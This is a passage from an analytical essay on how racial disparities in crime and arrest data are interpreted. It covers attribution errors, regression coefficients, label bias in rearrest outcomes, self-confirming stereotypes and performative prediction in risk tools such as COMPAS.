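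The sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois reviewed the book in 1897 and pointed out that several European cities had recently had death rates as high as those of Black Americans in cities, yet nobody treated these rates as a trait of the white race. For *The Philadelphia Negro* (1899), he went door to door in the city's Seventh Ward, recording how people lived and worked. He acknowledged that crime among Black Philadelphians was a serious problem and traced it to slavery and its aftermath, the recent arrival of many migrants from the South, and employers who shut Black workers out of most trades. He added that the courts favoured white defendants.

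Hoffman and Du Bois largely agreed that the gaps existed, so better tables of the same kind would not have settled their dispute. Hoffman's argument by elimination worked only if the people he compared lived in conditions that were alike. Du Bois's survey showed how much those conditions differed, even within one city.

In *The Anatomy of Racial Inequality*, the economist Glenn Loury describes this mistake in general terms as attributing a difference produced by a system of social interactions (an endogenous difference) to a cause outside that system (an exogenous cause). In one of his examples, an observer correctly notes that Black business borrowers default more often, all else equal. They may do so because banks are less willing to extend them further credit in a crisis.

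Some invented numbers show how this could happen. In each of two groups, 10% of borrowers lose a major customer during the year. Those who get an extension recover, and those who don't default. Banks grant extensions to 80% of white borrowers in trouble and 40% of Black borrowers in trouble. The default rates are then

0.10 × 0.20 = 2% for white borrowers
0.10 × 0.60 = 6% for Black borrowers

The borrowers are equally competent and honest, yet one group defaults three times as often. A banker who expects 6% of the Black borrowers to default next year will be right as long as the banks keep behaving as they do. If he concludes that Black borrowers are less responsible, he is wrong, but his accurate forecast will seem to him to confirm that conclusion. Loury uses a similar example, of taxi drivers who avoid young Black men, to explain how a stereotype can produce its own evidence.

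Loury considers blaming a supposed deep cultural flaw the same error as blaming a biological trait, since both place the cause inside the group. His main concern is political, because someone who thinks the cause is exogenous to society sees nothing to reform. He notes that boys are over-represented both among pupils who do well in maths and science and among prisoners. People treat the first disparity as a sign that schools are doing something wrong, but they seldom ask what society is doing to produce the second, because they tacitly assume that boys are like that. Loury uses the comparison to show that people need a theory of what caused a disparity before they can decide what to do about it. He does not claim that the assumption about boys is false.

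Loury suspects that drug policy shows the effect for race. A drug market needs buyers as well as sellers, but ruining a college student's life over a purchase strikes many people as worse than jailing a young seller. He argues that because those who bear most of the punishment are disproportionately Black, the public feels less need to examine the policy. He presents this as plausible speculation, and supporting it would require evidence like that of Bridges and Steen.

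His account is easy to apply too broadly. The lending example shows that a gap can arise without any difference between the borrowers, but it doesn't show that a particular gap arose that way. Du Bois had to investigate to find that out. The account probably doesn't fully explain why twenty-year-olds commit more violence than sixty-year-olds, because biology is likely to play some part.

A group difference with a social origin can still be a real difference between the people themselves. A child who spends twelve years in a bad school may leave it reading poorly. An employer who tests for this is not making Ross's error, because the poor reading is now a fact about that person. The employer would make Loury's error by concluding that people from that neighbourhood cannot learn to read well. Whether character or situation explains an act is therefore a separate question from how a group difference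 arose.

### What a coefficient on race measures

Hoffman's argument by elimination has a modern form. An analyst regresses rearrest on race, age, sex and prior record, finds a nonzero coefficient for race, and concludes that the remaining difference must be due to race itself.

Take an invented county in which rearrest depends only on whether a person has a steady job. A quarter of people with one have a new arrest, and 65% of people without one do, whatever their group. In group a, 35% have steady jobs, and in group b, 65% do. The rearrest rates are

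0.35 × 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.51 for group a
0.65 × 0.25 + 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.39 for group b

When the court's file has no column for employment, the regression coefficient for membership of group a is 0.12. Adding that column reduces it to zero, although the people are the same. The coefficient depends on what else is in the file, so it can't measure the effect of race.

A coefficient of zero is just as easy to misread. In the county described earlier, rearrest depended only on prior arrests, so group membership added nothing to the forecast. But if hiring discrimination had led to group a's extra prior arrests, it would be responsible for the whole gap, and a regression that held prior arrests constant would hide its effect.

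In *The Table 2 Fallacy* (2013), Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland named the general mistake of reading every coefficient in a model as the same kind of effect. The name refers to the table in which medical papers often list the coefficients. In their example, an analyst wants to estimate the effect of HIV infection on stroke and adjusts for smoking and age. Those adjustments suit the question about HIV, but the smoking coefficient measures a different kind of effect. It leaves out any effect of smoking that runs through HIV infection, and the analyst has not tried to adjust for what leads people to smoke.

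A coefficient on race is also hard to interpret as an effect, because an effect usually means what would happen under some intervention, and nobody can assign race. Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson offer a way round this in *On the Causal Interpretation of Race in Regressions Adjusting for Confounding and Mediating Variables* (2014). They interpret the coefficient left after adjustment as the gap that would remain if something else, such as childhood income, had the same distribution in both groups. Under this interpretation, in the county with the employment column, the fall from 0.12 to zero would mean that raising steady employment in group a from 35% to 65% would close the gap.

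That reading assumes that having a job makes people less likely to be arrested. If addiction both keeps people out of work and gets them arrested, providing jobs will prevent fewer arrests, although the regression would look exactly the same. The advantage of VanderWeele and Robinson's reading is that research could test it, since a county can run an employment programme and see whether arrests fall.

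The same caution applies to ProPublica's regression, in which Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher COMPAS score. The 45% is not the size of a penalty that the software applies for being Black. COMPAS is not given the defendant's race, so the difference must come from answers that differ between the groups and that the regression left out, such as those about friends and drug use, or from how the regression handled the inputs it did include. The difference could still reflect unfairness if those answers predict offending poorly.

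### What readers do with disparity figures

If people tend to explain group differences by the nature of the group, merely publishing a difference might affect policy. *Racial Disparities in Incarceration* (Hetey and Eberhardt, 2014) reports two experiments that tested this. In the first, a researcher approached white registered voters at a train station in the San Francisco Bay Area and showed them a 40-second video of 80 mug shots. Some of the 62 participants saw a video in which 25% of the men were Black, close to the share in California's prisons. The others saw one in which 45% were Black, close to the share among people serving time under the state's three-strikes law, which imposed 25 years to life for a third felony, however minor.

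The researcher then offered them a real petition to soften that law. Of those who had seen fewer Black inmates, 52% signed, compared with 27% of those who had seen more. The two groups had rated the law equally harsh, and on average both thought it too harsh.

The second experiment used statistics instead of photographs. Hetey and Eberhardt told 164 white New Yorkers that their state's prison population was either 40% or 60% Black, and asked whether they would have signed a petition to end the police's stop-and-frisk programme. A third of those given the 40% figure said yes, compared with only 12% of those given the 60% figure. The 60% group also scored higher on a scale of concern about crime, which Hetey and Eberhardt take as part of the explanation.

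The first result is fragile. In the first group 15 of 29 people signed, and in the second 9 of 33 did. With one more signature in the second group, the difference would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The second result is much stronger statistically, though it concerns a hypothetical petition. The evidence for its proposed mechanism is weaker, because two of the four questions on the crime scale asked how justified and how necessary stop-and-frisk was. People who approve of a policy tend not to sign a petition against it, whether or not they fear crime.

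Later experiments have had mixed results. Rucker, Duker and Richeson (2024), in *Structurally unjust*, showed 241 white Americans figures putting the prison population at either 40% or 60% Black and found no difference in their support for three-strikes laws. In a second study, with 245 people, those who saw the 40% figure supported such laws more than those who saw no racial breakdown. In a third, with 873 people, those who saw the 40% figure supported punitive policies less, but this time they were also told that Black people make up 13% of the American population. The comparison may have made the figure look like a sign of unfairness, but the third study also measured punitiveness differently, so it is hard to know whether the comparison explains the change. Adam Dunbar, in *Arguing for Criminal Justice Reform* (2022), found that highlighting racial inequities did not change support for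 reform.

One reason for the mixed results may be that readers already have different explanations in mind. In *Racial Attributions in the Justice System and Support for Punitive Crime Policies*, Peffley, Hurwitz and Mondak (2017) surveyed 611 white, 305 Latino and 288 Black residents of Washington state. They asked how much various causes contributed to Black people's higher rates of arrest and imprisonment, and then asked about the death penalty. Some respondents first read the argument that the death penalty is unfair because Black people are more likely to be executed for the same crimes.

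Among respondents who had not read the argument that executions are racially unfair, explaining the disparity by Black people's dispositions had little bearing on support for the death penalty. Among those who had read it, predicted support ranged from about 40% for people who gave dispositions no weight to over 90% for white and Latino respondents who gave them the most. White respondents who gave dispositions heavy weight became more supportive of executions after reading the argument, but it made almost no difference on average across all white respondents.

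Peffley and colleagues measured these beliefs rather than assigning them, so something correlated with them could be responsible. Their scale is also flawed, because a respondent could accept one of its two items, that Black people are "just more likely to commit crimes", as a statement about rates without having any view of the cause. The other item, that they are "more aggressive by nature", is plainly about disposition. Still, Stephens-Dougan found a similar split on a different subject. *White Americans' Reactions to Racial Disparities in COVID-19* reports a preregistered experiment on 591 white Americans, in which information about racial disparities in the disease made racially prejudiced participants respond less favourably to safety precautions.

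Describing a group difference can do harm, but harm should not be treated as the normal result, since several experiments found none and one found the opposite. The evidence gives little support for keeping disparity figures from the public, and nobody could have audited COMPAS by race without them. The evidence gives more support for taking care over what accompanies the figures. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing and Facts* describes research in which facts about criminal justice had minimal effects when presented alone, but facts about racial disparities raised support for many reforms when the text also appealed to pragmatism.

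Supplying an explanation does not always help. *Data figleaves*, an article on a Cardiff University blog, points out that a prison statistic can show that a group is over-represented but not why. A speaker who wants to blame the group can reply that an inherent tendency is the best explanation, and the listener needs some knowledge of history and sociology to answer that claim.

### Accurate rates, wrongly projected

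In *Beyond accuracy*, the philosopher Jessie Munton (2019) argues that someone who misreads a disparity can be at fault as a reasoner even if all their numbers are right. She separates the accuracy of a statistical belief from its projectability, the range of new cases to which one can properly extend it. A belief about a statistic includes an implicit idea of the circumstances in which the statistic would hold, which she calls its modal profile. If that idea is wrong, the person will make bad inferences from a true figure.

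Two people can interpret the 51% recidivism rate for Black defendants in Broward County differently. One understands it as the rate for people whom the county arrested and scored in 2013 and 2014, given its policing and job market at the time. The other understands it as what Black defendants are like. They may make the same forecast for the following year, but they will disagree about what would happen in another county, or in Broward after a large employer opened there. The second person will also see less reason to check whether the rate would differ in those cases.

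Loury's banker makes the same error. He knows the default rate but is mistaken about the conditions under which it would change. Munton's account can therefore identify an error even when the believer is not hostile and the statistic is true. The error is also not limited to beliefs about people. Someone who has only visited a café on Mondays and comes to believe that it is always empty makes it too. Emerick and Hildebrand's demand for an explanation before any projection has much in common with Munton's view. They contrast the third sons of their earlier example with first sons. Being a first son mattered in many historical societies, and patterns involving first sons would continue for as long as the customs behind them lasted.

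The word "implicit" is the weak point, because a person who says only that 51% had a new arrest can deny holding any view about other circumstances, and it may be difficult to prove otherwise. In practice, people reveal their view by how they use the figure. A county that keeps using an old rate after a bail reform has treated the rate as stable, even if its officials say they don't believe it is.

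In a later paper, *Lost in (Modal) Space*, Munton (2023) suggests that proportioning belief to the evidence helps people to know the actual world but may hinder them from learning how things could be otherwise, and that this can make some neglect of demographic base rates rational. Her argument seems more persuasive for a legislator considering a jobs programme than for a judge estimating what a defendant will do in the next two years. Even the legislator need not ignore the base rate if she remembers what it depends on.

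### Whether a model can commit an attribution error

A risk model estimates associations without identifying their causes. A predicted probability of 30% means that about 30% of people with similar records were arrested again. That can be true whether bad character, bad luck or bad policing led to the arrests. An attribution error requires a claim about causes, and on this argument only people make such claims. A judge who reads the 30% as a measure of how dangerous the defendant is by nature makes this error, and the remedy would be better training or a clearer report.

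The opposing argument starts with the inputs that people choose when they build the model. Nearly all the inputs to a tool like COMPAS describe the defendant, including his age, record, friends and opinions, while few describe what other people do, such as whether local employers hire anyone with a criminal record. A model can only assign weight to the inputs it has, so the effects of a missing situational factor are included in the weights of whichever personal inputs are correlated with it.

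The arithmetic is simple. Let X be 1 if an officer records that a defendant has a poor attitude to work, and let S be 1 if no employer near his home will hire people with records. Suppose the chance of rearrest is

P(Y = 1 | X, S) = α + βX + γS

and that the share of defendants living in such an area is higher by δ among those with X = 1. If the file has no column for S, the weight on X becomes β + γδ. With β = 0.05, γ = 0.20 and δ = 0.5, it is 0.15. Two thirds of the weight on "poor attitude" then comes from the lack of employers. The forecasts are still right on average for defendants with each answer, but the table of weights has the form of Ross's error, with part of the situation counted as character.

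The names that developers give to inputs and outputs add to this. A column headed "poor attitude" encourages readers to explain the result by the person's attitude, and "high risk" sounds like a description of a person, as "tall" does. The judge who rejected Paul Zilly's plea deal after seeing his scores saw a label that did not include Zilly's circumstances over the next few years.

The first argument is right that the estimate itself contains no mistake about causes. An agency that used it only to decide how many probation officers to hire would commit no attribution error. But this defence does not cover the whole tool, because people chose which facts to record and what to call them, and those choices can reflect a theory of crime even if nobody stated it. Training judges to read the output more carefully would not add the missing column to the data.

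Munton's distinction applies here because a 30% estimate, like any statistic, has a modal profile. It holds for people with this record under the conditions in which the developer collected the data. A score sheet that prints only "high risk" omits those conditions, so the reader has to guess them. The sheet could instead report that, of 100 people in the county with similar records and the supervision available at the time, 30 were arrested again within two years. That wording would not correct the weights, but it would make readers less likely to mistake the county's past record for a fact about the defendant's nature.

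## What a group difference in rearrest data measures

The statement that 30 of 100 people with similar records had a new arrest describes police records. A court usually wants to know how many of them committed a new crime, but no agency has a list of those people. Developers therefore fit risk tools to recorded arrests or convictions, and researchers check the tools against the same kind of records. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, adds that the gap between recorded and actual crime varies with place and time, for instance with local police resources.

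In Broward County, the recorded recidivism rate was 12 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. How well this gap measures a difference in new crimes depends on whether an offence was equally likely to be recorded in both groups.

### From an offence to a record

*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) describes the path from offence to conviction as a funnel. The police first have to learn of the offence. A victim or witness may report it, or officers may discover it themselves, as they often do with drug possession and drunk driving. An officer who has found the offender can make an arrest, issue a fine or citation, or give an informal warning that leaves no record. After an arrest, officials decide whether to bring charges, and a court decides whether to convict.

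Most offences never lead to an arrest. Victims or others reported only about two in five violent victimisations to the police in 2019, according to national survey estimates cited in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021). ("Proxy" here means a stand-in for an outcome, not an input to a model.) Police cleared by arrest 45.6% of the violent offences and 17.6% of the property offences they knew about in 2017, according to FBI figures in *Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson, 2019). The two sources define violence slightly differently, but together they suggest that roughly one violent crime in five leads to an arrest.

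Police also sometimes arrest the wrong person. Leaving those cases aside, the recorded rate for any group is a product:

recorded rate = share who offend × chance that police arrest an offender

Using convictions instead of arrests removes some mistaken arrests from the data. But convictions also depend on the decisions of prosecutors and courts, who may treat the groups differently too.

### Equal offending and unequal arrest

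In machine learning, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict is called a label. Label bias is a gap that varies by group between the recorded outcome, such as arrest, and the outcome of interest, such as offending. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, use the term more broadly, for any error in measuring the outcome. They show that if the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by independent random noise, giving a model more inputs will not make its predictions of the true outcome worse, but that this is not guaranteed when the error is systematic.

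In a hypothetical example, two groups have 1,000 people each, and 300 people in each group commit a new offence within two years. Police arrest 40% of the offenders in the first group and 60% in the second. One model is group-aware, meaning it receives each person's group as an input. The other is group-blind and has no proxies for group membership.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
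| People who offend | 30% | 30% |
| Offenders whom police arrest | 40% | 60% |
| Recorded rearrest rate | 12% | 18% |
| Group-aware prediction | 12% | 18% |
| Group-blind prediction | 15% | 15% |

The group-aware model predicts arrest correctly. But a judge who reads its output as the risk of offending will think that people in the second group are one and a half times as likely to offend as people in the first, when both groups are equally likely to offend. The group-blind model correctly gives both groups the same risk, although its 15% estimate is half the true rate of offending.

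Checking the models against arrest records would favour the group-aware one. It is calibrated to those records, while the group-blind model gives everyone the same score even though 12% of one group and 18% of the other have a new arrest. Error rates based on arrest records are also unreliable, because some people offend without being arrested. This was true of 180 of the 880 people in the first group with no new arrest, and 120 of the 820 in the second. An audit like ProPublica's would count any of these people whom a tool had rated high risk as false positives.

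The records alone cannot show whether this happened. If 24% of the first group and 36% of the second had offended, and police had arrested half the offenders in each, the recorded rates would again be 12% and 18%, and the group-aware model's comparison would be correct. Equal recorded rates can also result from unequal offending. Offending rates of 30% and 20%, with arrest chances of 40% and 60%, both produce a recorded rate of 12%.

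A moderate difference in policing could produce the gap in rearrest rates in Broward County. Suppose that 65% of each group had committed a new offence within two years, and that police had arrested 78% of the Black offenders and 60% of the white ones. The recorded rearrest rates would then be 51% and 39%, which match the actual figures. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) concludes that COMPAS is unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffending. The calibration results by race support the claim about rearrest, but the claim about reoffending requires evidence about who gets arrested for which offences.

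### Distorted records and real differences

Mayson, a law professor and former public defender, traces group differences in predictions to two sources. The data or the method may distort what happened, or the predicted event may actually have been more common in one group. She observes that some people in the debate assume every racial gap in crime data is distortion, while others assume every gap reflects a difference in offending, and that they make no progress while those assumptions are unstated.

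To address distortion, Mayson recommends predicting something closer to the harm the law is meant to prevent. If no available record measures that harm fairly, she thinks officials should stop making the prediction rather than use "any arrest" just because it is easy to count.

If the groups really do offend at different rates, altering a tool to hide the difference will make it fail to predict more of the crimes committed by members of the group with the higher rate. Most crime occurs between people of the same race, so most of the additional victims would also belong to that group. Mayson would leave the estimate unchanged and have officials respond to it differently, by supporting high-risk people where possible instead of restraining them.

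Giving both groups the same score corrects a mistake about offending in the table above, but it would create one if the true offending rates were 24% and 36%. The groups can also differ in both offending and the chance of arrest. For example, offending rates of 25% and 30%, with arrest chances of 48% and 60%, produce the same rearrest rates of 12% and 18%. Mayson accepts that it will sometimes be impossible to separate the two differences.

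### Drug offences

The evidence of distortion is strongest for drugs, because researchers can ask people about their drug use without relying on the police. Mayson cites findings that Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police have arrested Black people for it much more often. Even Slobogin (2021), who defends risk tools in *Preventive Justice*, accepts that arrests for drug possession are skewed, and thinks the same is probably true of most misdemeanours. He attributes this both to biased policing and to poorer people being more likely to commit these offences where others can see them. The second cause could produce label bias even if every officer were impartial.

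Zilka and colleagues analysed a national survey that asks people whether they have used or sold drugs or driven under the influence. Among men who admitted to these offences, Black and Hispanic men were more likely than white men to have been arrested. But respondents may lie, perhaps more in one group than another, and the survey leaves out people in prison.

To see how much unrecorded crime could matter for risk tools, Zilka and colleagues calculated scores on four published scales for 10,000 people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. They first compared Black and white people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest records. Black people's scores were higher by 0.5 to 2.8% of each scale's range.

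Zilka and colleagues then estimated the total number of offences in each group by dividing its arrests by the chance of arrest. If a group has 50 arrests for an offence and one offence in ten leads to an arrest, its members committed about 500 offences, and 450 are missing from the records. The researchers simulated these missing offences, assigned more of them to people with more arrests, and matched people again on their total offences. The gap grew to between 4.5 and 11% of the range. Under these estimates, a white person typically commits more offences than a Black person before building up the same arrest record, and the tools use only the record. The result therefore concerns the criminal histories that tools use as inputs (feature bias) as well as the outcome they predict.

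The exact figures deserve little weight because Zilka and colleagues applied national arrest rates to one Texas county, and nobody knows how unrecorded offences are spread among people with arrest records. The gap between Black and white people persisted when they varied their assumptions. The results for Hispanic people showed no comparable increase and were unstable.

### Violent offences

If drug arrests are misleading, a developer could predict only arrests for violence. The psychologist Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp, of the federal courts' administrative office, studied 34,794 federal offenders in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism* (2016). According to Mayson, they consider arrest for a violent offence a valid measure that is free from racial skew in law enforcement. Slobogin also prefers violent outcomes, partly because race seems to affect those arrests less. He also objects on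 moral grounds to keeping people in prison beyond their minimum sentence because they might commit a misdemeanour.

Fogliato and colleagues give three reasons for this view. The racial mix of violent offenders in victim surveys roughly matches the mix among people arrested. Earlier studies of police data found that Black violent offenders were less likely than white ones to be arrested. Officers also have less discretion over whether to arrest someone for violence than for a minor offence.

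Fogliato and colleagues examined the question on a larger scale, using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Every incident involved one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. The table gives the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
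| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

The gap is in the opposite direction from the one for drugs. If the same pattern held for all violent crime, arrest records would understate the difference in offending between Black and white people. But the data cover only incidents known to the police, and crimes with Black victims are generally more likely to be reported. Since most violence is between people of the same race, that would offset some of the gap.

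Much of the gap comes from where offenders live. In Tennessee, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis and 54% in and around Nashville. Within each city, the rates for Black and white offenders were similar. But Memphis had 51% of the state's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with white offenders, which pulled down the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders. Detroit had a similar effect in Michigan.

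These differences between places are a problem for a risk tool whether or not they affect racial comparisons. Suppose two people each have a 20% chance of committing one more assault, one in Memphis and the other in Nashville. At those arrest rates, the first has about a 5% chance of a new arrest and the second about 11%. Rape so rarely leads to an arrest that a tool predicting arrest for any violent crime will also tend to underestimate the risk from people likely to commit sex offences.

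Fogliato and colleagues also tried to isolate the role of race with regressions that adjusted for the people involved, the circumstances and the police agency. For robbery, the odds of arrest were about 27% higher for white offenders than for Black offenders. The difference was close to zero for both kinds of assault and not statistically significant for rape and murder. But these estimates depended on the mix of cases. White offenders were typically more likely to be arrested when the victim was white, but this association was weaker or even reversed when the victim was Black, so no single correction for race would suit all the incidents.

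The data do not show why arrest rates are lower where more of the offenders are Black. Police may put less effort into less serious violence against Black victims. Residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them, or agencies may record incidents differently.

Skeem, Lowenkamp and Slobogin seem to be right that violent rearrest is a better outcome than any rearrest for comparing Black and white defendants. The evidence gives little reason to think that violent rearrest data generally exaggerate Black offending. Equal treatment on average does not rule out bias, though, and the variation between cities and offences is large. Violent arrests are also rarer, so designers have to choose between more meaningful data and more plentiful data, as *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* puts it. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission concluded that it could not predict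 violence accurately enough to justify giving the scores to judges.

### Correcting the recorded outcome

An analyst who knew the chance that an offender in each group is arrested could easily correct the records. Dividing 12% by 0.4 and 18% by 0.6 gives the true offending rate of 30% in both groups. But if the analyst wrongly put the second group's chance at 50%, the estimate for that group would be 36%. This ten-point error would create a six-point gap in estimated offending, as large as the gap in the original records. Mayson objects to such corrections because the size of the distortion is rarely known, so an adjusted model may match neither the data nor any reality that its designers can demonstrate.

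Recent work has not removed this difficulty. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists several methods for countering label bias and notes that they depend on simplifying assumptions. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) says the bias in arrest data is very hard to measure and depends heavily on crime type and location. It considers adding police intelligence to the arrest data, but warns that the intelligence may also be racially biased.

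*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a test instead of a correction. The test checks whether a recidivism model predicts rearrest better than it predicts something it should not be measuring, such as whether the defendant is under 25. This could expose a tool that does little more than flag young people. The test cannot show that rearrest is a valid stand-in for crime, because it has to assume this, and the paper calls that assumption debatable.

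Another approach is to choose the inputs with label bias in mind. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer offences to get the same record, so if the neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime, they are less likely than the other person to offend again. They are still more likely to be arrested again, so adding neighbourhood to the model improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of offending.

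Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derived a general rule for models that are linear in the input. The developer should leave out an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is associated with the recorded outcome in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. The developer can see the first association in the data, but usually not the second. They illustrated the rule with 25,918 felony cases from a large American county, for which they simulated future offending. Leaving out neighbourhood gave better predictions if they assumed that people from heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age and record. Including it gave better predictions if they assumed a strong enough association in the opposite direction.

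They suggest measuring the true outcome in a smaller sample where possible. This has worked in medicine, where Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues collected data on both patients' spending and their later illnesses. A commercial tool had used spending as its outcome. With these data, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found that a model predicting spending from patients' current health alone identified more high-need patients than one that also used past spending and demographics. The nearest equivalent for crime is to ask people confidentially what crimes they have committed. Fogliato and colleagues point out that such studies have mainly followed young people in particular places, and their results may not apply to older defendants elsewhere.

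### What an undistorted difference leaves open

Suppose a county obtained a perfect record of offending, and it showed rates of 24% and 36% for two groups. That would rule out distortion in the data, but it would not explain why the rates differed. Mayson argues that a real difference is not evidence of an innate tendency to commit crime. Where crimes of poverty are more common in one racial group, she attributes this to segregation and a lack of resources and opportunity. Similarly, she attributes white men's disproportionate share of major financial crime to their holding most of the senior positions in finance.

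Skeem and Lowenkamp largely agree. They write that group differences in risk scores can be valid and can reflect differences in neighbourhoods, education and employment. Someone can therefore trust violent arrest data without making the error Loury describes, of placing the cause inside the group. Slobogin grants that there are strong sociological grounds for calling the higher Black crime rate unjust, but he replies that this is an objection to the whole criminal justice system, which punishes people for those same crimes, not to risk tools in particular.

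## How acting on a group prediction can help make it true

If two groups actually offend at different rates, the criminal justice system may be one cause of the difference. People can lose their jobs because they are jailed, and being out of work may make them more likely to offend again. If a county detains more members of one group because that group has a high rearrest rate, the detentions could help keep the rate high. The new rearrests would then seem to confirm the prediction that members of the group are likely to reoffend, even though detention had helped cause some of them.

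### The links in the loop

This is a causal loop with several links, and each link needs its own evidence.

| Link | Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Belief or score to treatment | People treat the group differently because of the prediction | Similar cases decided with and without the prediction |
| Treatment to behaviour | The treatment changes what people do, or which people take part | Similar people who received different treatment by chance |
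| Treatment to recording | The treatment changes how much of what people do enters the records | A measure of offending that does not depend on the police |
| New data to belief or score | People revise the prediction using the altered records | The data behind each revision |

A feedback loop can change how people behave, what gets recorded, or both. If extra patrols in a neighbourhood lead to more drug arrests, the increase may reflect label bias and does not show that patrols make anyone use drugs.

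A loop can also exist but be weak, because its total effect is the product of the effects at each step. Suppose a score leads judges to detain an extra 10 of every 100 people in a group, and detention raises a person's chance of later rearrest by 10 percentage points. The score then adds one rearrest per 100 people, which is small compared with the 12-point gap in Broward County. The effect could matter more if it is repeated over many years or combined with similar effects in schools and hiring.

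The effect can even have the opposite sign, since detention may prevent the very crime that a score predicted.

### Stereotypes that confirm themselves

The example of taxi drivers, from Loury, shows how a loop can start from a false belief about two identical groups. Take two groups of 1,000 men who might hail a taxi, and suppose that 10 men in each intend to rob the driver. Drivers believe that the first group contains more robbers, so they often pass its members by. A man who expects a long wait may give up on taxis, and Loury thinks it plausible that waiting puts off honest men more than robbers. If it discourages 80% of the honest men and 20% of the robbers, those still hailing taxis are

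990 × 0.2 = 198 honest men
10 × 0.8 = 8 robbers

Robbers now make up 8 of the 206 people in the first group who still hail taxis, or about 3.9%, compared with 1% in the other group. A driver who refuses passengers when the risk is above 2% will be right, by his own standard, to refuse the first group. The drivers have only changed which people in that group hail taxis. Nobody has become more dangerous, and fewer robbers from the group are hailing taxis than before.

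The result depends on honest men being easier to discourage than robbers. If waiting also put off 80% of the robbers, 2 would remain among 200 men, and the rate would still be 1%. Loury offers no measurement of this difference, and it could not be calculated from the drivers' robbery figures. A single driver could not test it by stopping for everyone, because the honest men will not come back for one taxi. Most drivers would have to do the same for long enough that people noticed.

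*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, published by Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury in 1993, presents a formal model of self-confirming stereotypes in the labour market. Workers decide whether to pay for training. Employers cannot see who trained, but they see each worker's group and a test result. In a simplified version with invented numbers, half of trained workers pass clearly and half get an unclear result. Among untrained workers, 80% fail clearly and 20% get an unclear result. Employers hire everyone who passes, but they hire workers with unclear results only if at least 80% of the workers with unclear results in the same group are trained.

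If employers trust a group, its trained members always get the job and its untrained members get it 20% of the time, so training raises a worker's chances by 80 percentage points. If employers distrust a group, they reject everyone with an unclear result, and training raises a worker's chances by only 50 points. Let the cost of training vary evenly across workers, from nothing to the full value of the job. Then 80% of the trusted group and 50% of the distrusted group will find training worth the cost. Among workers with unclear results, the trained share is

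0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 91% in the trusted group
0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 71% in the distrusted group

Each figure falls on the side of the 80% line that employers expected. The two groups started with the same abilities and costs, but one now has fewer trained workers. Coate and Loury also found that affirmative action does not always break the loop. If a quota leads employers to lower their standard far enough for the distrusted group, its members have less reason to train.

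Loury applies the same reasoning to housing in *Racial stigma and its consequences* (2005), describing residents who panic when a few Black families move in, sell below market value, and so cause the decline they feared. Like his lending example, these models don't show how a particular gap arose, since drivers and employers could see the same figures if the group had differed from the start. To tell the cases apart, someone would have to change how the group is treated and see whether the gap closed.

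### Accurate predictions on data the model helped to create

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of this problem in machine learning. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank expects a customer to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

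Ordinary machine learning searches for the model with the lowest expected error on fixed data. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model, writing θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that arise once people act on that model. A model with settings θ is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower expected error on D(θ). Retraining a stable model on D(θ) will therefore produce the same model.

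A version of their main example, restated as a gap between two groups, shows what this means. Let g be the gap in recorded rearrest if nobody acted on predictions, and let ε be the fraction of any predicted gap that treatment adds to the recorded one:

recorded gap = g + ε × predicted gap

Suppose g is 9 percentage points and ε is 0.25. A developer who trains on the original records predicts a gap of 9 points. Once courts act on that, the recorded gap is 11.25 points. Retraining on the new records raises it to about 11.8, and it eventually settles at

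g / (1 − ε) = 9 / 0.75 = 12 points

At that point, the predicted gap and the recorded gap are both 12 points. An auditor who compares predictions with new arrests will find no error in the gap, even though using the tool caused a quarter of it.

The same 12-point gap could come from a county where predictions had no effect and g was already 12, or from one where detention prevented crime. With an ε of −0.25, an underlying gap of 15 points would settle at 12, so the crime prevented by detention would hide part of the difference. An analyst cannot distinguish these counties by the tool's accuracy after deployment and needs to know what would happen under a different policy.

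Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from a performatively optimal one, which has the lowest error on the data that the model itself brings about. In their example, with two groups whose rates lie equally far above and below 50%, the optimal model would predict a gap of g/(1 − 2ε), or 18 points, and the actual gap would be 13.5 points. The optimal model overstates the gap but still has a lower average squared error than the stable one, because it pushes outcomes further from 50%, where they are easier to predict. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore have a reason to widen the gap.

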